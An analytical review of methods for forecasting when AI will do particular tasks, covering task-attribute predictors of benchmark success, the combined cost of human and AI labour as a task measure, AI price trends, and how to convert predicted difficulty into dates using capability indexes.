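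The ablations, in which Ge and colleagues left out some of the information, are less encouraging for forecasting. At each stage, they kept the 15 ratings with the largest weights:

| Information available to the judges | SWE-bench Verified | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.718 | 0.718 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.710 |
| And the codebase | 0.797 | 0.713 |
| And the tests | 0.833 | 0.728 |
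| And the reference solution | 0.845 | 0.774 |

Someone forecasting when AI will do a task that nobody has done has no reference solution, and often no tests. When the judges saw only the problem statement, about half of the improvement remained on SWE-bench Verified and none remained on GSO. The solution mattered much less on the other two benchmarks, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 the problem statement alone was enough for nearly the whole improvement.

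The choice of judge can also matter. When ratings and embeddings were combined, changing the judge made little difference on three of the benchmarks, but on GSO the AUC was 0.80 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 0.70 with GPT-5.4, and the lower score is no better than the baseline.

### Good rankings, wrong dates

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If every predicted difficulty were two units too low, all the predicted chances of success would be too high, but their order and the AUC would stay the same. With ability growing by one unit a year, however, every forecast date would be two years too early.

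Predictions are calibrated if AI systems succeed at about 30% of the tasks with a predicted success rate of 30%. Ridge regression can be poorly calibrated for hard tasks because its penalty pulls predictions towards the average difficulty. If the penalty is too strong, very hard tasks will look easier than they are, and AI systems will seem closer to doing them.

Treating a predicted difficulty as exact causes another error. Suppose the prediction is three units above a system's ability, which gives a 5% chance of success. If the true difficulty is equally likely to be one unit or five units above the system's ability, the average chance is 14%. A forecaster should therefore average the chance of success over the plausible difficulties instead of calculating it only for the middle one.

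Ge and colleagues report AUC as their main measure and describe their predictions for an unseen benchmark as a coarse first estimate. A researcher could check calibration by grouping held-out tasks by predicted success and comparing each group's average prediction with its actual success rate.

Faulty tasks can make the difficulty estimates wrong. Ge and colleagues point out that some tests check for things the problem statement never mentions, and others accept incomplete solutions. They cite research finding that such faults can misstate agents' performance by up to 100%. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found faulty tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

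Faulty tests can make a task seem much harder than it is. Suppose a task has a true difficulty of 0, so that agents with ability 2 solve it 88% of the time, but the tests reject 80% of correct solutions. Only 18% of their attempts then pass, and the success model estimates the task's difficulty at about 3.5. If such faults are more common in tasks with elaborate tests, the regression will put a positive weight on elaborate tests.

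This would improve the AUC because the held-out tasks have the same kind of fault. The upper bound includes the faults too. A high AUC therefore shows that attributes predict which tasks agents will pass under the benchmark's grading, which is useful to a benchmark designer but could mislead someone forecasting real work. Removing the tasks that auditors flagged and refitting the weights would show how much the AUC depends on those tasks.

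### General scales for any text task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method designed to apply to any text-based question, not just to coding. It rates each question on 18 demands, from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. For example, a question about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne secretly moves it may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

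Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and recognising relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in existing sources, and volume, which is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs. Human completion time is therefore one of the 18 attributes, and atypicality is close to Erdil's availability of training data. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

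GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. It can so allow for one attribute mattering more when another is high, which ridge regression cannot do.

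They compared this with two predictors that use the text of the question directly. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used averaged word embeddings. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Questions to predict | AUC, ADeLe ratings | AUC, fine-tuned Llama | AUC, word embeddings | Calibration error, ADeLe ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
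| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 | 0.011 |
| From unseen tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.022 |
| From unseen benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 | 0.037 |

The calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates in groups of similar predictions. On familiar tasks the ratings give no better ranking than a fine-tuned model, but they perform much better on unfamiliar ones. Once the questions have ratings, training also takes only four seconds per model on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

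These AUCs aren't comparable with the ones for coding agents. Each of these predictors covers a single model, so always predicting the model's average success rate gives an AUC of 0.5. Ge and colleagues pooled strong and weak agents, which raises their baseline above 0.5.

The AUC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unseen benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the questions were too easy for the best models, leaving too few failures on very demanding questions. This is a problem for forecasting, which mostly concerns the best models and the hardest tasks.

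The same two models also show why AUC and calibration need separate checks. On unseen benchmarks, the predictor ranked GPT-4o's successes and failures much better than o1's, but its calibration error was higher for GPT-4o (0.058) than for o1 (0.015).

*ADeLe*, Microsoft's announcement of the published research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUC does not measure the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would already have been right 71% of the time.

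Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature* under the same title, with a supplement that covers other AI raters, other sets of scales and the effect of perturbing the ratings. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team says that volume was a very predictive scale, but that a single attribute has limited predictive power. It also acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version. The first battery consisted of text questions, few of which involved agents, so it provides little evidence about long agentic work.

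### Why the residual test found so little

The larger residual test of METR's tasks found almost no useful attributes among about 25, but it covered only what human completion time had left unexplained. Ge and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues predicted success from total difficulty, so their positive results need not conflict with that finding.

An attribute can correlate with difficulty but not with the residuals left after predicting difficulty from human completion time. Suppose, with invented figures, that solution complexity correlates 0.7 with completion time, time correlates 0.8 with difficulty, and complexity matters only because complex solutions take longer. Complexity will then correlate 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with difficulty and not at all with the residuals. Several of the 15 coding ratings, such as solution complexity and how much of the codebase the agent has to understand, probably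 partly measure task length.

SWE-bench tasks vary much less in length than METR's, so length explains less of the variation in their difficulty and leaves more for other attributes to explain.

The coding ratings also had practical advantages. Most had several levels instead of yes or no, the judges saw reference solutions, and the regression could add up many small effects.

Researchers could test how much the ratings add by predicting success on held-out tasks from human completion time alone, then from time and the ratings together. SWE-bench Verified has rough time categories and METR has measured times, so both would be suitable. A large improvement would mean that time alone is far from sufficient for predicting success. If the improvement were small, the ratings would mostly be an easier way to estimate task length, which would still be useful now that long human times are so hard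 to collect.

### What can go wrong in a forecast

With many attributes and few tasks, a regression can fit patterns in pure noise. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If someone rated those tasks at random on 15 attributes, an ordinary regression would on average appear to explain 50% of the variation in their difficulty. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it would appear to explain only 3%. Ridge regression and testing on held-out tasks guard against this, but data are scarce for long tasks.

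Choices made before the final test can also make a method look better than it is. Ge and colleagues picked their 15 ratings from 28 candidates because they were consistently useful on the four benchmarks. They made this selection on a different random split of the data, which reduces the bias, but the tasks were the same. They also chose the best of 17 embedding models by its results on SWE-bench Verified. The bias is probably modest for the ratings because there are few of them.

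Predictions that rely on details of one benchmark can be less accurate on another, as happened with the embeddings. Adding them to the ratings raised the AUC from 0.743 to 0.763 on new SWE-bench Pro tasks, but lowered it from 0.696 to 0.674 when SWE-bench Pro was the unseen benchmark. A forecaster should generally prefer a short list of meaningful attributes, even if it fits slightly worse.

Correlated attributes make the weights hard to interpret. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the scale for learning and abstraction had correlations above 0.8 with two other scales. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set, but those six aren't necessarily the ones that cause failure, because a scale can stand in for another that it is strongly correlated with.

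The difference matters when attributes that occur together in a benchmark don't occur together in real work. Suppose length is the only real cause of difficulty, but long tasks in the benchmark are always hard to check too. As in the example with two identical attributes, ridge regression gives half the weight to each. The predictions will be good on the benchmark, but for a job with long tasks that are easy to check, the model will include only half the effect of length, and its forecast dates will be too early. Ge and colleagues suggest finding real causes by comparing pairs of tasks that differ in only one respect, such as the same bug with and without a precise error message.

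Even correct weights can go out of date as developers change how they train models. Erdil recalls a 2013 economics paper in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers would do well at tasks where people can specify the problem and evaluate the result, because a programmer had to write the rules. Deep learning removed the need for written rules, but clear criteria still matter because developers can use them for reinforcement learning. Since the attribute now matters for a different reason, there is no good reason to expect its weight to have stayed the same.

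If AI judges become good enough to score fuzzy work during training, the weight on checking should fall again. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in the worked example, the difficulty of the settings page would drop from 2.9 to 1.7, and the chance of success would rise from 29% to 57% with no change in the system's general ability. If ability grows by one unit a year, a forecast with the old weights would be more than a year too late for that task. Fitting the weights separately for models from each year would show whether they are rising or falling.

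Statistical methods that discover attributes from the results have a similar problem. The Fulcrum researchers suggest looking for a few hidden factors behind the portfolio, and the ADeLe Team describes three attempts to do this with language models' benchmark scores, which found three, one and two factors. Such an analysis can't detect an ability that all current models have, or that none of them has, because that ability doesn't explain differences between their scores. The ability may still determine which new tasks AI can do in five years.

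Erdil's strongest argument against relying on past results alone is that they may include no successes on the kind of task being forecast. A 2016 list by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images, and a regression on the results of that time would have had no successes in these areas to learn from. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some competence, and first-principles reasoning is much better for tasks that it can't do at all. The first claim seems right, but the second is harder to judge because he counts the failures of extrapolation and not those of first-principles forecasts. The availability of training data and the difficulty of providing rewards are probably most useful as reasons to expect the regression's weights on particular task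 attributes to change.

A portfolio also loses much of the appeal of human completion time. Most people have some idea of how many of their tasks take a day, so they can check whether a benchmark's mix of lengths resembles their own work, but nobody has a similar sense of how many tasks combine a checking difficulty of 4 with an unfamiliarity of 2. Three five-point scales have 125 combinations, and eight have about 390,000, which is too many for any benchmark to cover.

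A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by converting predicted difficulty back into hours, as BRIDGE does, and saying that a task is about as hard as a typical eight-hour software task. Another option is to combine the attributes with a simple, fixed weighting that people can understand. Measuring tasks in money does this, since wages already combine hours with skill. The Fulcrum researchers prefer the combined cost of human and AI labour as the headline attribute.

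## Measuring a task by the combined cost of human and AI labour

The combined cost of a task is what everyone who worked on it earned for the time they spent, plus the running cost of the AI systems they used:

$$\text{combined cost} = \sum_{\text{people}} (\text{hours} \times \text{hourly rate}) + \text{AI running cost}$$

If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends six hours on a task and uses $40 of AI, the combined cost is $640. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) The forecasting procedure stays the same, except that the axis shows dollars instead of minutes.

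Combined cost is a cost of production, which can differ greatly from the price a client pays because urgency and budgets also affect the price. The weak relationship between client prices and success on SWE-Lancer is therefore only indirect evidence against measuring tasks by combined cost. Production cost and price are easy to confuse. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues asked freelancers what each project had cost to produce, then used the answer as the project's dollar value.

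Nobody seems to have tested how well combined cost predicts difficulty. If everyone earns the same hourly rate and nobody uses AI, cost is hours multiplied by a constant, so it predicts AI success exactly as well as human completion time does. Any improvement over completion time therefore has to come from differences in pay or from the way people use AI.

### What cost adds to hours

The main practical advantage of measuring combined cost is that people can work as they normally do. Human baselines for long tasks are hard to collect, partly because few engineers now want to spend days programming without AI. With this measure, engineers can use whatever agents they like, and the researcher adds the cost of the agents to the cost of the engineers' labour.

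Cost can also combine several people's work. If a developer spends ten hours on a feature at $80 an hour, a reviewer two hours at $150 and a manager one hour at $120, the labour cost is $1,220. If the task were measured by human completion time instead, someone would have to decide whose hours count.

Labour cost accounts for differences in skill through wages, but only if pay rises in proportion to speed. For example, an expert who needs two hours at $200 an hour and a junior who needs ten hours at $40 an hour both cost $400, so the measure is the same whoever does the task. Pay often doesn't rise that way, because it depends much more on general skill than on familiarity with one codebase. METR's maintainers were many times faster than outside contractors on the same issues, and no normal pay gap is that large.

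Wages also depend on where people live, how scarce their skill is and whether the job requires a licence. The projects Mazeika and colleagues collected took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, or about $22 an hour. At $100 an hour, the same work would cost more than four times as much. Even $22 may be high for the freelancers they recruited, who had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour.

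A standard hourly rate for each occupation and level of seniority would remove the effect of location. Wages would then be a reasonable way to add junior and senior hours within one occupation. They are much less reliable for adding hours across occupations, as in the earlier example of the chip designer.

### When the same task gets cheaper

A year later, better AI lets the engineer do the same task in two hours with $90 of AI. The combined cost falls 55% to $290.

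Falling task costs can badly distort a forecast. Say the best model in the first year can do half of $640 tasks on its own, and its successor can do half of the tasks that used to cost $1,280. If those tasks have also become 55% cheaper, they now cost about $580. Measured in current costs, the 50% point has fallen from $640 to $580, so a much better model looks slightly worse.

The measure is partly circular because it depends on the AI capability it is supposed to forecast. When AI does the whole task, the combined cost is just the cost of running the AI. In MirrorCode, for example, an AI rebuilt gotree for $251. By Epoch AI's time estimate, an engineer paid $100 an hour would have cost between $8,000 and $68,000 for the same work.

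Circularity can also make combined cost look like a better predictor than it is. Suppose two tasks each cost $1,000 without AI. AI can do nearly all of the first, so its combined cost is $120, made up of $100 for an hour of a person's time and $20 for AI. AI is no help with the second, which still costs $1,000. If current models pass the first task and fail the second, combined cost will seem to explain the difference, but only because it already reflects how much AI helps. It won't help a forecaster predict which of two $1,000 tasks AI will do first when both are beyond current AI.

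The problem is smaller when researchers record the costs before the models they want to predict are built. For example, they can fairly use costs from 2026 to predict which tasks the models of 2027 will pass. These costs might be a better predictor than human completion time, since tasks on which AI already saves people a lot of time may be the next ones it can do alone. The earlier test on held-out models would show whether this is true.

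### Dated baskets and how to link them

The Fulcrum researchers suggest keeping separate baskets of tasks, such as one from the second quarter of 2026 and another from the first quarter of 2027. Each task keeps the cost it had when its basket was made. A forecast would then refer to "tasks that cost $2,000 in the second quarter of 2026", and later improvements in AI would not change which tasks those are.

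Eventually, models will pass nearly everything in the old basket, and the forecaster will need harder tasks from a newer one. Those tasks have 2027 costs, which aren't comparable with 2026 costs. One way to link the baskets is to pay new people to do some of the 2026 tasks again with 2027 methods:

| Shared task | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2027 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's task above | $640 | $290 | 0.45 |
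| A task where AI helps little | $1,000 | $800 | 0.80 |
| A task where AI helps a lot | $400 | $100 | 0.25 |

The geometric mean of the three ratios is about 0.45. A new task that costs $900 in 2027 would therefore count as a $2,000 task in 2026 money. Simple price indices link two periods in the same way, by averaging the price changes of products on sale in both.

The result depends on the averaging method. The total cost of the three tasks fell from $2,040 to $1,190, a ratio of 0.58, which would make the new task worth about $1,540. The result also depends on how much AI helps with the new task. It would have cost $1,125 in 2026 if AI helps as little as with the second task, or $3,600 if AI helps as much as with the third. Linking baskets separately for different kinds of work would reduce this error, but each kind would need enough shared tasks.

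Mazeika and colleagues have a measure that re-costs a fixed set of projects, which they call autoflation:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost},\ \text{cheapest successful AI cost})}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

If two projects cost $1,000 and $500, and an agent can complete the second for $20, the cost of the pair falls from $1,500 to $1,020, so autoflation is 32%. However, the formula assumes that each project is done entirely by humans or entirely by AI. If AI halved the human hours on the first project but couldn't finish it alone, autoflation would stay at 32%.

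### What linking cannot fix

Adjusting only the AI part of the bill for falling AI prices would be simpler, but it can't predict how people will change the way they work when AI gets cheaper. If AI of the same quality became ten times cheaper, this adjustment would reduce the engineer's $40 to $4 and put the task's cost at $604. The real cost in the example was $290, because the engineer used far more AI and spent four fewer hours on the task.

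New tasks also make it hard to compare costs between years. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much an index can miss when it follows only continuing products. From January 2025 to July 2026, the posted prices of AI models already on sale fell by about 7% a year per token (the unit of text for which AI companies charge). At a constant level of capability, prices fell by about 40% a year, because new models were released at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed. Similarly, a 2027 basket may contain projects that nobody would have attempted in 2026. Those projects have no 2026 cost, and we can't work one out from the tasks that both years' baskets share.

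The tasks people hire others to do also change. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, over two years Upwork posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall, perhaps because clients now write drafts with ChatGPT. Posts that involve AI are also more likely to combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before. So the remaining jobs aren't representative of the old ones, and a "task" may no longer cover the same work.

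*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that even which of two tasks costs more can change when the price of the tokens a model reads changes relative to the price of those it writes. For example, a model might read ten million tokens and write 100,000 for one task, and read one million and write one million for another. At $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the tasks cost $10.50 and $6. If the price of reading falls by 90%, they cost $1.50 and $5.10, so no single conversion factor is right for both tasks.

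Zhu's results suggest that checking whether the shared tasks keep the same order in both baskets isn't enough to test a link. Zhu removed six of the ten benchmarks that tie the capability scale together because they showed signs consistent with contamination (models may have trained on the questions). The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but one estimate of the annual price fall dropped from 59% to 32%. A forecast also depends on the distances between tasks, so two baskets can put tasks in the same order and still give very different dates.

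### How fast AI is getting cheaper

In their main estimates, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025, *The Price of Progress*) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly five- to tenfold per year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices, then fitted a trend in cost while holding the score constant. These estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

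*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report for Epoch AI by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, found a faster fall. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, taking into account how many tokens it used. For example, o3 reached one score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004.

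| Estimate | What it covers | Change in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA Diamond, fixed score | 5.3-fold fall (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mock AIME mathematics, fixed score | 11.7-fold fall (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, fixed score | 4.7-fold fall (0.7 to 32) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Five benchmarks, fixed score | 13-fold fall |
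| Zhu | Per token, fixed capability | 1.7-fold fall (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhu | Per completed task, fixed capability | No clear change |

The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is the most relevant to software work, but it is also the least certain. It is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

In the main version of Zhu's analysis, the cost of a completed task fell by a factor of 1.6 a year, but the interval runs from a 4.3-fold fall to a 1.9-fold rise, so the result doesn't show that prices stayed flat. Token use per task was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure. An earlier version of the paper reported a fall in cost per task, but Zhu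 has withdrawn that result.

Some of the disagreement arises because Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. This doesn't seem to explain all of it, since even among the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data, prices per token fell by only 37% to 57% a year, or roughly twofold at most. The studies also cover different periods, and the cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token.

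The fall in costs also slows as a capability ages. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman found that costs fall by about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or fivefold a year. A constant annual discount would therefore be wrong for most tasks in a basket.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running the best available model on the benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best results required larger models and more reasoning. This cost can rise even while the price of achieving a fixed score falls. Someone who always uses the best model may therefore spend more on AI each year, as the engineer in the example did.

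Uncertainty about AI prices matters less for tasks that still need a lot of human work. If the engineer's $90 of AI became 40% cheaper and nothing else changed, the task would cost $254. If it became 13 times cheaper, the task would cost $207. One extra hour of human work would add more than this $47 difference.

### Recording both costs on the same task

The AI cost of a task also depends on choices unrelated to its difficulty, such as which model is used and how it is instructed. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Claude Fable 5 on its general index, at about a third of the cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent given the original text of one software issue succeeded 47% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 99% at higher settings. With more structured instructions,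 it almost always succeeded.

The total should also include the cost of failed attempts and human checking. If an attempt costs $5, succeeds half the time and needs half an hour of checking at $100 an hour, each success costs $110 on average. With the same checking, a model that costs $15 per attempt but succeeds 90% of the time lowers this to about $72. Choosing a model by its price per attempt alone would therefore lead to a higher total cost.

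There is very little data on human and AI costs for the same tasks. Mazeika and colleagues report human hours, human costs and AI costs, but the AI agents worked alone, and they left out projects that required interaction with other people. MirrorCode has AI costs but only guesses of human time. Neither has records of people and AI doing a task together, which are the data most needed to measure combined cost.

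Companies whose engineers already work with agents could collect this data fairly easily. They would need to record each person's hours and seniority, the AI models used, the tokens read and written, and the date. Recording only a total, such as $640, would not be enough, because nobody could later recalculate it with different wages or AI prices, or tell whether a fall to $290 came from cheaper AI or fewer hours of human work.

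## Turning predicted difficulty into a date

Once a forecaster has predicted how difficult a task is, whether from hours, cost or several attributes, the remaining question is when AI systems will be able to do it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate every model's ability and fit a trend through the best models at each release date.
2. Predict the target task's difficulty on the same scale.
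3. Find the date on which the trend reaches that difficulty. The best model should then succeed about half the time.
4. Repeat step 3 with other plausible difficulties and trends to get a range of dates.

If ability grows by a constant amount g per year, step 3 is

$$T = \frac{d - a}{g}$$

where T is the number of years from now, d is the task's difficulty and a is the best model's present ability. If the predicted difficulty is wrong by s, the date moves by s/g. An error in g builds up over the whole wait. For small, independent errors, the standard deviation of the date is roughly

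$$\sigma_T \approx \frac{1}{g}\sqrt{s_d^2 + s_a^2 + T^2 s_g^2}$$

where the three s terms are the standard deviations of the difficulty, the present ability and the growth rate.

Suppose ability grows by 14 points a year with a standard deviation of 2, a task's predicted difficulty has a standard deviation of 7, and present ability is known exactly (the standard deviations are invented). The predicted date for a task one year away is then uncertain by about six months, nearly all of it from the difficulty. For a task five years away, the uncertainty is about ten months, mostly from the growth rate. Recording better task attributes therefore helps most with tasks AI is close to doing.

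The range is also lopsided. The five-year task arrives ten months late if growth is 12 points a year instead of 14, but only seven and a half months early if growth is 16. For long waits, it's better to draw many random values of d, a and g, calculate a date from each set, and report the percentiles.

### What an error costs in months

BRIDGE estimates a task's difficulty from AI results and converts it into human completion time. Liu and colleagues grouped models by release date into two-month windows, took the most capable model in each, and converted its ability into the human completion time of a task whose difficulty matched that ability. The resulting time horizon doubled about every six months. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies human completion time by 2.26, which is 1.18 doublings, or about seven months of progress at that rate.

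Any error that is a multiple of human time can be converted in the same way:

$$\text{months} = \log_2(\text{factor}) \times \text{doubling time in months}$$

| Error or gap | Doublings | Months, if horizons double every 6 months | Months, if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time wrong by a factor of 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| One BRIDGE unit (factor of 2.26) | 1.2 | 7 | 5 |
| Domain gap of 40 | 5.3 | 32 | 21 |
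| Domain gap of 100 | 6.6 | 40 | 27 |

The last two rows show the gap METR found between software and visual computer use. METR estimates the lag at about two years, which fits the four-month column.

Faster progress shortens the delay caused by a badly measured attribute as long as the gap stays constant, but the gap may change. If software horizons doubled every four months and computer-use horizons every six, a 40-fold gap today would mean a lag of 32 months, which would grow to 38 months in a year.

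Disagreement about present ability also shifts every forecast date. Liu and colleagues estimate Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about two hours, while METR estimates it at nearly five. The gap is 1.3 doublings, so two forecasters who started from these figures and both assumed a six-month doubling time would be almost eight months apart on every later date.

All these dates are for a 50% success rate. Raising a model's success rate on a task from 50% to 80% takes an extra 1.39/a units of ability, where a is the task's discrimination in BRIDGE's success model. The average discrimination is 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for the professional tasks in GDPval. At seven months per unit, going from 50% to 80% would take about two and a half months on a typical METR task and about nine months on a typical GDPval task. Some of this difference may come from the AI judge that marked GDPval, since noisy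 marking makes tasks look less discriminating.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Few long tasks have measured human completion times, so forecasters also need an ability trend that doesn't depend on those times. The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

The method relies on models that were tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose one model was tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark, a second only on the easy one, and a third only on the hard one. The first model's two scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is, so the other two models can be compared. Ho and colleagues did this for all models and benchmarks at once, using the basic success model with a slope for each benchmark. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out models with results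 on three or fewer benchmarks. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing the scores.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, the old common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points.

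In its latest analysis, with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared that month. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the acceleration in April 2024, with about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. At 14 points a year, an error of 5 points in a target's difficulty moves the predicted date by about four months.

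Epoch AI publishes curves that show the expected score on each benchmark at any ECI, which a forecaster can use to place a target on this scale. If the curve for a hypothetical benchmark crosses 50% at an ECI of 170, the trend gives a date of about 1 January 2027. This method doesn't work for single tasks, because the index uses only overall benchmark scores.

Epoch AI also publishes a 90% band around the trend, which reflects both the uncertainty in the index and how far individual models fall from the trend line. The line reaches 165 in late August 2026, while the upper edge of the band reaches it in late April and the lower edge in late November. So even when a target's difficulty is known exactly and the forecast looks only a few months ahead, the range of dates spans seven months.

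### From the index to hours

Ho and colleagues also connected their capability scores to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models with both measurements and tested it on the rest:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

where C is the model's capability. On the held-out models, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Predictions from a single benchmark were usually worse. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared too few models with METR's data, and the median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. For SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench it was negative, which means that guessing the average would have been better. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. The figure of 0.85 isn't very secure either, since the held-out set seems to have had only about ten models too.

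The conversion is very sensitive to capability because the horizon grows exponentially with it. An extra 0.1 units of capability makes the horizon 45% longer. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the horizon becomes 7.6 times as long each year. It therefore doubles every four months, although Ho and colleagues report about five months in their main text.

The forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting the forecast capability of about 4.4 into the formula gives roughly 1,900 hours, which is 48 weeks of 40 working hours or 11 weeks of 168 hours. The forecast therefore seems to use 168-hour weeks. Reading "17 weeks" as working weeks would understate it by a factor of about four, or two doublings.

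### What a single number hides

An index like this works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category (such as two mathematics tests) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of this correlation is due to differences in when the models were released. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks with results from many years correlate more strongly than benchmarks that cover only recent models.

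Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the combinations of benchmarks that explain the most variation in models' scores. The first combination, which gives every benchmark a positive weight, explains about half of it. The second is much weaker and barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at agentic work but worse at vision and mathematics, and the top five are all Claude models.

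The first combination has two possible explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything when it rises. Or developers may work on each kind of task separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and improve everything at once because customers want models that can do everything. The Claude pattern slightly favours the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't produce equally good results in mathematics, but this is weak evidence according to the analysis.

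If there is one underlying ability, the index trend should apply reasonably well to tasks outside the benchmarks. If improvement comes from separate work on each domain, the date for a new kind of task depends on when developers start working on it, and the index could rise for years while AI still can't do the task.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro three points above Claude Opus 4.5, a gap equal to more than two months of progress. Liu and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher and suspect that the two indexes disagree because they use different benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on Ho and colleagues' results without adding any information. However, when Ho and colleagues repeatedly left out random benchmarks, growth stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. The growth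 rate therefore seems less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks than the ranking of any two models is.

Another objection is that the modelling assumptions determine which steps on the scale count as equal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Ho and colleagues' own checks give the objection some support. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as their S-shaped curve did (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864). This is a minor problem for a target that today's models have nearly reached, but a forecast five years ahead assumes that the next 70 points will take as long per point as the last 20.

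### Checking a forecast against later results

A forecaster can test the whole procedure by pretending to be in the past:

1. Choose a cutoff date and use only models released before it to estimate abilities, difficulties, attribute weights and the growth rate.
2. Set aside some tasks as well, so that their difficulty has to come from their attributes.
3. For each of these tasks, predict the date on which the best model will reach 50%, with a range.
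4. Compare the predictions with what newer models did. Report the average error in months, whether the dates were mostly early or late, and how often the true date fell within the range.
5. Do the same with two simpler forecasts, one that uses only human completion time and one that gives every task the same average difficulty.
6. Repeat with several cutoff dates.

A good result proves little unless it beats the simpler forecasts, because almost any method will correctly predict that newer models do better. If five extra attributes reduce the average error from seven months to six, they may not be worth collecting. Testing several cutoffs can also show whether attribute weights are shifting.

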